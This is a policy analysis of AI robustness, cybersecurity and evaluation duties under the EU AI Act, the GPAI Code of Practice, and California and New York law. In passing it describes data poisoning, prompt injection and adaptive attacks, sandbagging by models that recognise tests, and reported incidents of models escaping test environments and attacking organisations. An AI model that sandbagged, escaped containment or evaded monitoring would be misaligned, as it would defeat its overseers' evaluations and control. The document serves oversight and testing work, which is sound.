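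Providers have gained some time to prepare. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the deadline for systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and university admissions, to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

### What Article 15 requires

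| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 15(1) | Systems achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" |
| 15(2) | The Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods |
| 15(3) | Providers declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| 15(4) | Systems are "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning after sale do not reinforce their own biased outputs |
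| 15(5) | Systems resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance |

Computer scientists usually call a system robust if it copes with both accidents and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that Article 15 uses the word only for accidents and deals with attacks under cybersecurity. If diagnostic software starts to miss tumours when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, it has a robustness problem under Article 15(4). It has a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5) if someone alters the images to hide the tumours.

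The wording also suggests different levels of protection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, but only "resilient" to attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents, perhaps because providers have more control over them. This is a fair reading, but it has odd results. If a traffic system misread a road sign because of a sticker, the provider would owe drivers more protection if a careless student had put the sticker there than if a saboteur had. Regulators would do better to base both levels on the harm a failure can cause.

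Neither level means perfection. Providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, and Article 9 accepts some remaining risk.

### The attacks it names

Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these problems:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data that a model learns from;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a pre-trained component;
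- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make the model go wrong;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model;
- model flaws.

Some of these attacks take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model of any size misbehave in response to particular prompts.

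The list is not exhaustive, so providers need a way to recognise other AI-specific weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the same system with fixed, human-written rules in place of the AI model. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific. A stolen administrator password is not an AI-specific weakness, because the thief could get into either version. The test is less clear for a job applicant who manipulates a CV to get a better ranking, since people can trick keyword filters too. The test is useful for initial sorting, but a provider should not ignore a weakness just because older software would share it.

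"Model flaws" is the vaguest item. Nolte and colleagues found no established technical meaning for the term and could not tell whether it covers only programming errors. They propose reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific weakness.

### What the article leaves open

A high-risk system usually combines a model with other components, such as databases, sensors, input filters and a user interface. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the JRC, the Commission's research service, instead expects security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where defences for single components cannot be fully effective.

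Testing the whole system matters more than testing its components, because component results can be hard to combine. Suppose a hiring system has three filters, each of which stops 90% of manipulated CVs. If the filters fail independently, 0.1% of the manipulated CVs get past all three, but if the same CVs fool every filter, 10% do. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in both cases.

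The Act also lets providers choose how to measure accuracy. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and difficult conditions, so a convenient metric can hide a serious failure. These invented results are for software that looks for tuberculosis in 1,000 X-rays, 20 of which show the disease:

| | Old X-ray machine | New X-ray machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
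| False alarms | 49 | 39 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 94.9% |

With the new machine, the software misses 12 of the 20 patients instead of two, even though it is perfectly robust when measured by overall accuracy. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which providers pick the metric that makes their system look good. A regulator should therefore ask providers to name their metric before the test and explain why they chose it.

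The law also leaves "consistently" undefined. Researchers often measure fluctuations by the variance of a score over time, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. But a limit on variance would also penalise a system that steadily improves. Requiring that the score never fall below a set minimum would be simpler and closer to the law's purpose.

Article 15 has two further gaps. First, its explicit rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning after sale. A system that no longer learns can still change the world it makes predictions about, and its accuracy may then fall. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) covers this case. Second, Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, although staff training and access rules often matter just as much for security.

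Nolte and colleagues want European standards and Commission guidelines to turn the vague terms into technical requirements, define the levels of robustness, cybersecurity and consistency, and explain how to assess a system and its components. They also want these documents to cover organisational security measures and feedback loops in systems that no longer learn. They leave specific metrics and thresholds to later research.

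### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that no general definition can settle these questions. A provider first has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"). For example, a filter that selects safe videos for children had better reject some harmless videos than show a harmful one, while a shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. The provider then has to specify which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"), which depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

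Two studies tested software that looks for disease in medical images. One tested software for detecting kidney cancer in tissue samples against six known attack methods, each at three strengths. The other trained software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, to see whether it could still recognise tuberculosis-related features in a different population. Both measured how well the software separated sick from healthy patients before and after the attack or change of population, but neither test could replace the other.

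The comparison is a good argument against one universal robustness test. However, a provider cannot choose only one of the two kinds of test, because Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. If the maker of the tuberculosis software thinks nobody would attack it, the maker should record that judgment in the risk assessment, where an inspector can challenge it.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance:

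1. General standards set common principles and terms.
2. Standards for each field, such as healthcare, list the changes and attacks that matter there, their causes and possible remedies.
3. An online repository, which the European standards bodies maintain, recommends current tests, metrics and benchmarks and describes their limits.
4. Providers propose new methods and share their experience through the repository. These contributions are only informative until the standards bodies update the official recommendations.

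The repository should also help providers choose among regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing a system under realistic conditions.

The repository is the most valuable part of this proposal, because benchmarks can become obsolete within months and a European standard takes years to develop. Its legal status is a problem, though, because the Commission can hardly assess and cite the repository again every time someone adds a test. A cited standard could instead require providers to consider whichever tests are recommended in the repository on the day they test. Someone other than the providers would also have to approve the tests, since a company has little reason to propose one that its own product fails.

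### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the AI standards. By December 2026, the ones most relevant to Article 15 were still in preparation:

| Number | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comments and a vote (the "enquiry") since May 2026 |
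| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft at the enquiry stage since 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

The quality-management standard was the first to receive a citation, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It describes how a provider should organise its work, so it does not specify how robust the product must be. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed as drafts the cybersecurity standard and the risk-management standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

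The robustness standard is furthest behind. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité lists accuracy and robustness together as part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework". The standards bodies have since made transparency part 2 and separated accuracy from robustness. Accuracy is now part 4, under DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project, and robustness is part 5, under a separate project that DIN opened on the same day.

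CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, answers some of the questions Nolte and colleagues raised. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, so the term covers more than programming errors. It also includes organisational measures and adds prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that conflict with its intended use. For each type of attack in Article 15(5), it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. The testing chapter covers what the attacker knows, which events require a new test and which results are acceptable.

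The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings, which leaves little room for pass marks for different kinds of system. One of the draft's principles lets providers use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided they justify this in their documentation. That is sensible while techniques are immature, but inspectors would then have to judge the provider's justification instead of checking a number.

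General standards will probably leave most thresholds to providers. The JRC thought it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy thresholds or a way of measuring robustness for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to explain how providers should choose metrics and under which conditions they should test. The Commission may find this hard to accept, since it has objected to standards on electromagnetic interference partly because they let manufacturers define their own performance criteria. The standards could avoid this objection by fixing the test conditions and the minimum evidence, even if thresholds vary with the system's use.

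The quality-management standard offers a rough guide to the timetable. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the final vote closed on 11 June 2026, about four months before the citation. If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation would follow in May. January may be optimistic, because the cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months late.

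The schedule for the robustness standard leaves almost no room for delay. The quality-management draft took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that speed, the robustness draft would have to start its enquiry by early December 2026 to be cited before the duties begin. Otherwise, providers would have to show compliance with Article 15(4) without a cited standard.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip the final vote, and so be published sooner, if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. This is reasonable for a standard on documentation but riskier for one on security, where a useless test could be published even after an expert has pointed it out. The quality-management standard still went through a final vote.

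Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency about test conditions is particularly important because a small change in them can decide whether a system passes.

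### Why a single score ages

A provider could test a system, report that it stopped 99% of attacks and keep using that figure for years. But the figure would apply only to one version of the system, on one date, against the attacks the tester happened to try. The provider may update the model the next month and, more importantly, attackers read about defences and change their methods.

Researchers simulate this with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The results have been bad for the defences:

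| Study | Defences examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) | 9, for image recognition | 6 failed completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 13, mostly for image recognition | All 13 failed |
| Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) | 12, for language models | Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them |

The developers of most of the 12 defences in the 2025 study had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. They had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks, or against attackers who made little effort to adapt, which can produce such low rates without any cheating. The 2020 study is more worrying in this respect, because the developers of its 13 defences had generally tried to include adaptive attacks and still missed the ones that worked.

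Together, the three studies are strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to how well new ones will work. They do not show that every defence is worthless. They cover only 34 defences, and one researcher, Nicholas Carlini, took part in all three. Researchers who want to demonstrate a problem may also choose defences they expect to break, though the 2018 study is less open to this criticism because it examined the defences of a certain type that one leading conference had accepted.

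Commercial models have become harder to attack, but they were still far from secure in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that, by the developers' own figures, the success rate of prompt injection had been falling. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In one large competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks.

That competition drew about 1.8 million attempts, so only around 3% succeeded. A provider could truthfully advertise the 3% and a critic could cite the one-in-two chance. The 3% is an average over single attempts, including many clumsy ones, while one in two is the chance that a capable attacker succeeds within ten attempts. A success rate therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts and the time, money, skill and access that the test allows.

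The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures part of that budget directly. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this roughly fortyfold increase, because the experts defeated both models. They had also found a general way past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

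These figures are for general-purpose models, not hiring software or medical devices, but they matter for Article 15 because many high-risk systems will use such a model as a component. Developers have also worked harder on safeguards against biological misuse than on most others, so a provider should not assume that an ordinary product would resist attack for seven hours.

### What a test without failures proves

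Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to break a system and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below 0.1%. If the tester makes only 100 attempts and all of them fail, they can only rule out rates above about 3%.

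Even 0.1% may be too high if attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For a medical device that an attacker can reach only once, a 0.1% attack success rate might be acceptable. On a public website that allows unlimited attempts, someone will almost certainly get through at that rate. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. A provider could often reduce the risk more, and at lower cost, by limiting how many attempts each user can make.

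All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, as if the attacker were rolling dice. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. In this illustration, both attackers start with a 0.1% chance, but the second one's chance doubles after every 100 attempts:

| Attempts so far | Chance of at least one success, no learning | Chance of at least one success, with learning |
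|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 | 26% | 50% |
| 500 | 39% | 96% |

The doubling is an assumption, because nobody knows how fast a real attacker would learn. But a tester who stopped after 100 attempts could not tell these attackers apart.

An attacker who finds one method that works can reuse it and share it with others. The success rate may then be close to 100%, whatever rate the earlier test measured.

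The tester's choice of attacks can also break the assumption. If a company takes 30 known attacks and tries 100 slightly different versions of each, it makes 3,000 attempts, but versions of the same attack will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 30 independent attempts and cannot rule out a success rate of 10%. Regulators should ask how many different kinds of attack a test included, as well as the total number of attempts.

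The formula is much more useful for accidents, such as errors caused by a new X-ray machine, because no attacker is looking for the software's weak points. If a provider randomly selects 3,000 images from the new machine and the software reads all of them correctly, the hospital can reasonably expect an error rate below one in 1,000 on similar images. The result covers only that machine and similar patients, so the provider still has to decide which changes to test.

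### What a regulator can check

A regulator can check three quantities if the rules define how to measure them, but no single number can show that a system will resist future attacks.

| Quantity | What the provider has to record | How an inspector can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a stated attack budget | Attempts, kinds of attack, successes, and the attacker's time, skill and access | Repeat part of the test and add attacks that the provider has not seen | The budget is too small, or the attacks are old |
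| Expert hours to first failure | Who attacked, what they knew, how long they worked and when they first succeeded | Hire an independent team for a fixed number of hours | Weak testers make a weak system look strong |
| Time to repair | When someone reported the failure and when the protection reached users | Compare dated reports and updates, then repeat the attack | The repair blocks only the exact attack in the report |

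The success rate is the easiest measure to compare between systems, provided that every test gives the attacker the same budget. A regulator should base that budget on what a real attacker could do. An applicant who wants to trick a hiring system might have a few evenings and no knowledge of the software, whereas a criminal group attacking a bank's credit-scoring system could hire specialists. Part of the test should stay secret, because developers could otherwise prepare for it, as carmakers did for the laboratory emissions test.

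Expert hours are more informative when nearly every system eventually fails. They are also harder to estimate, since one talented tester may need an hour for something that takes another a month. Several teams should therefore work separately. If they spend 210 hours in total without success, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the average time to a first failure is probably at least 70 hours. This is the rule of three again, and learning weakens it in the same way. The estimate also stops holding once someone publishes a working attack, because the next attacker may need only minutes. The provider should then have to retest without waiting for a yearly review.

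Repair time matters because even a well-tested system will probably fail at some point. In the earlier model of delay, if each defence lasts six months and each repair takes two, users are exposed a quarter of the time. Inspectors can verify repair time from ordinary records, without predicting future attacks. They should test the repair against the reported attack and close variants of it, and check that it has not made the system less accurate for ordinary users.

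A provider that builds its product on another company's model may be unable to repair the model, but it can still add a filter, restrict a function or switch the system off. Its repair time should run from the first credible report until users are safe, even if the permanent fix comes later. Otherwise, the provider could blame its supplier for months while the weakness remains.

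## Setting evaluation duties for the most advanced AI models

Many AI products run on a general-purpose model from another company, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act regulates these models separately. Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk, because a very capable model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The evaluation must use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and it must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. When the duties began in August 2025, no European standard contained such protocols. Standards bodies can take years to write a standard, as the think tank interface points out, so a code of practice fills the gap.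 Independent experts wrote the code in eleven months.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them. Signing gives less protection than following a cited harmonised standard, because adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

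### How the code defines the state of the art

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at the time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art. Where the code asks only for "appropriate" measures, the state of the art is often still the minimum.

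Because this definition mentions research, it is more demanding than the middle level in the Kalkar decision, which covers measures already in use. Read literally, it also means that once every provider adopts the best known test, that test becomes best practice and they all need a better one, even if none exists. It makes more sense to define the state of the art as the most effective method that anyone has shown to work, whether or not providers have accepted it.

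Earlier drafts attached key performance indicators to the measures, but the drafters dropped them, and the final text has no numerical pass marks for evaluations. Instead, providers define their own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one higher than the model has reached. The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the Commission, can therefore check how well a provider tested its model, but it has no common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

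### What the AI Office can check

| Subject | What the code requires | What the AI Office can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tests | Results that are accurate, reproducible and informative about real use | Sample sizes, test code, repeated runs |
| Elicitation | At least the skill of likely misusers, and the tools the model will have in products | Prompts, tools and extra training that the testers used |
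| Time | Enough to do the work, for example at least 20 business days for most tests | Dates on which testers had access |
| Outside evaluators | Independent and qualified testers, with two exceptions | Their reports, or the reasons for not using any |
| Choice of method | Written reasons for each method the provider relies on | The reasons, on request |
| Review | A review of the company's safety framework at least every 12 months | Dated versions with a list of changes |
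| Security | Protection against defined attackers | Security tests and incident records |

Elicitation matters because a model that can do a dangerous task may still fail it if the tester asks badly. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of writing a working cyberattack each time it tries. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who lets it try 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. The criminal might also give the model hacking tools or train it not to refuse. If a provider's own risk scenario includes such a criminal, a test with one attempt and no tools clearly falls short. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

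Providers must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are too few to catch many errors. If a software bug spoiled 20% of the runs, all five samples would look normal about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With 20 samples, this falls to about 1%. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so routinely.

The 20-business-day figure is only an example, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the code. But a provider that allows five days should be able to explain why its case was unusual. The written reasons for choosing a method are similarly useful, because an inspector can compare them with the research available when the provider chose it.

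A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It can also go without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, though the provider may disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.

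Under this second exception, the code does not clearly stop a provider from comparing each model with the one just before it. Ten successive improvements of 2% compound to about 22%, yet the provider could call each one minor. The AI Office should insist that providers compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

The code requires both scheduled reviews and updates triggered by events. Besides the yearly framework review, providers normally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They must also update a report if new evaluation methods materially improve the state of the art. However, this update is due only within "a reasonable amount of time", so a provider could delay it for months without clearly missing a deadline.

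The security goal is the most concrete part. Providers must plan for attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This is an attack budget in the sense of the previous section, and a provider can hire a team to simulate it. Over six months, €1 million is less than €17,000 per person per month, which is plausible for skilled criminals but far below what a state could spend.

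The same group of attackers becomes more dangerous as AI tools improve. The code leaves open whether the simulated attackers in a test may use the best tools on sale at the time or only those available in 2025. The AI Office should read it as allowing current tools, because the duty would then become stricter without any amendment, whereas a 2025 limit would slowly reduce its value.

### Who decides what is state of the art

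The code also leaves open who decides whether a new method qualifies. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose an answer in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. They argue that provider practice alone should not decide. Anyone, including academics and civil society, should be able to advance the state of the art with a measure that meets three criteria:

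- **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt it. Its developers may keep some details secret if publishing them would make it less effective.
- **Proportionality:** it offers a good balance of effectiveness and burden. A high or uncertain risk can justify a costlier measure.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can check the claims made for it.

In the process described in The Future Society's (2026) summary of the memo, experts would look for gaps in current methods, and anyone could submit evidence through a secure channel. The AI Office would decide whether a method qualifies, with advice from a panel of independent scientists on contested claims. It would then list the current methods in a register and restrict access to sensitive details.

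Suppose a university finds that giving a model a short round of extra training reveals hacking skills that ordinary prompting does not. A second laboratory reproduces the result, and the AI Office enters the method in the register in March. A provider that tests a new model in September with prompts alone would have to explain why it did not use the registered method.

There is a reasonable case for basing the requirements on providers' practice instead. Providers know the largest models best, and a method that works on a small model in a university may fail on theirs. Practice is also easier to prove than scientific merit, and companies can know in advance what the law requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with companies' voluntary commitments, and comparisons like this can supply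 the evidence of practice.

But this view is hard to reconcile with the code, which places the state of the art above what providers accept. The view would also let providers weaken the standard together. If every company gave outside evaluators one week, one week would become the standard. The standard would also depend on which companies count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight companies with the code, lists published safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

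What providers already do is the best evidence that a method is available. If one provider uses a method, its competitors can hardly call it infeasible, just as OSHA could rely on what the most advanced plants had achieved. A method that no provider uses may still be feasible, because they may all avoid it for convenience.

The memo's weakest criterion is proportionality. The code already lets providers adjust their efforts to the risk, so this criterion would count the burden twice, the same problem as with cost under the GDPR. A very effective but expensive test might never enter the register, and a provider with an unusually dangerous model would then have no official reason to consider it. It would be better to list the test with its cost and decide case by case who has to use it.

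A register would improve on TeleTrusT's ratings in one important respect, because a public authority would decide what qualifies instead of a panel that includes vendors. Each entry should have a start date and an expiry date, so that an authority investigating an incident in 2028 could look up what qualified in 2027.

### How much access outside evaluators get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to determine the state of the art for one part of the code, the access that outside evaluators need. They propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

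| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, answers and the model's written reasoning, including versions without safety training or filters | Instructions built into the product, topics in the training data, list and performance of safeguards | Best practice |
| 2 | Extra training, the probability of each word, responses of the safety filters | How the company ran its own tests, product settings | State of the art |
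| 3 | Full access to the model's internal calculations and its filters | Complete test reports, detailed contents of the training data | Beyond the state of the art |

Access to word probabilities, at level 2, makes it easier to measure how often a model gives a rare dangerous answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks of, so it does not replace open-ended testing.

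Deeper access also has risks. Evaluators could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design, and leaked information about weak points in the filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, on-site work and interfaces that keep the model on the company's servers. They consider level 2 access clearly feasible today.

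Companies have given outside evaluators uneven access. The research organisation Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. However, OpenAI let some evaluators train its models further, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. This evidence comes from public documents and predates enforcement, so practice may have changed.

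The three levels provide useful vocabulary, but how well they match the code is less certain. Charnock and colleagues assign at least 20 business days to level 1, which they call best practice. That figure comes from an example in the code, and they say companies often allow much less.

They also place level 3 beyond the state of the art, mainly because no outside evaluator has yet tested a closed commercial model this way. That again makes the limit depend on what providers currently do. Researchers have already shown on openly available models that internal access reveals dangerous behaviour that prompting does not, and the code lists some of this internal data among the access testers may need. Under the memo's criteria, the remaining question would be whether a provider can give such access securely, which a company could test by inviting one team to its offices.

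### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and under the Act the higher figure applies. The Office can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

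The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission had not asked every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

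By then, two companies had lost control of models during tests. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

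In November the Commission asked the companies how many incidents had occurred, what effects they had in the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin in December or January.

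The companies may have a good legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing at all. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. A model that a company never intends to release may therefore fall outside Article 55, however dangerous it is.

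The Commission could reply that a provider must manage risks throughout a model's life, which the code expressly says includes development before release. That argument is fairly strong for an early version of a model that later goes on sale, but much weaker for a model that is never released, because a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. Legislators who want to cover such tests should make the duty begin with training or internal use.

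Staffing is also a limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the responsible unit. In July 2025, the chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100, in a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

If 12 of the unit's 36 people worked in three teams that only repeated providers' evaluations, and each evaluation took a team 20 working days, they could finish about 33 a year. Ten providers that each released three models, and tested each one for the code's four specified risks, would produce 120 evaluations. By this rough calculation, the unit could repeat about a quarter of them, which is enough for random checks if companies don't know in advance which tests it will repeat.

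Without such checks, the AI Office depends on what providers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and how much computing power companies use.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

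| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
| Quality of evaluation | State of the art | The company's own framework | The company's own framework |
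| Outside evaluators | Required by the code, with exceptions | Company discloses whether and how it uses them | Company discloses whether and how it uses them |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

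SB 53 requires a company to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This is close to the view that provider practice should determine what is required, but the law doesn't require any particular level of testing. So a prosecutor who thinks a company's tests are five years out of date has no case if the company described them honestly and carried them out.

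In return, violations are easier to prove. If a company's framework promises outside evaluators two weeks and the company gives them three days, the prosecutor needs only the framework and the dates. Capita's missed one-hour target was convincing evidence for the same reason. But a careful company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable with hardly any precedent. Later amendments removed the ban, which made the law more predictable but left no direct limit on releasing a dangerous model.

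The maximum fines also differ greatly. A company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. A large developer might earn more than $1 million by releasing a model one day earlier, so the American laws will probably influence developers mainly through publicity.

### Compute thresholds that go out of date

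All three laws use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, to decide which models are important enough to regulate. This measure is convenient because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But a fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways.

One problem with the compute threshold is that it captures too many models. As chips become cheaper, ordinary companies can afford training runs that only the leading laboratories could once pay for. The EU safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The chairs warned in their statement that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them far from the frontier.

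Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let companies build very capable models with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

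Those models may therefore fall below the American threshold, though this depends partly on how one counts. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and other major changes to the original training run, and Anthropic may have counted differently. Anthropic would still have general duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But SB 53 requires a report on risks and test results only for each new model above the threshold, so the public might not get such a report for some of the most capable models in the world.

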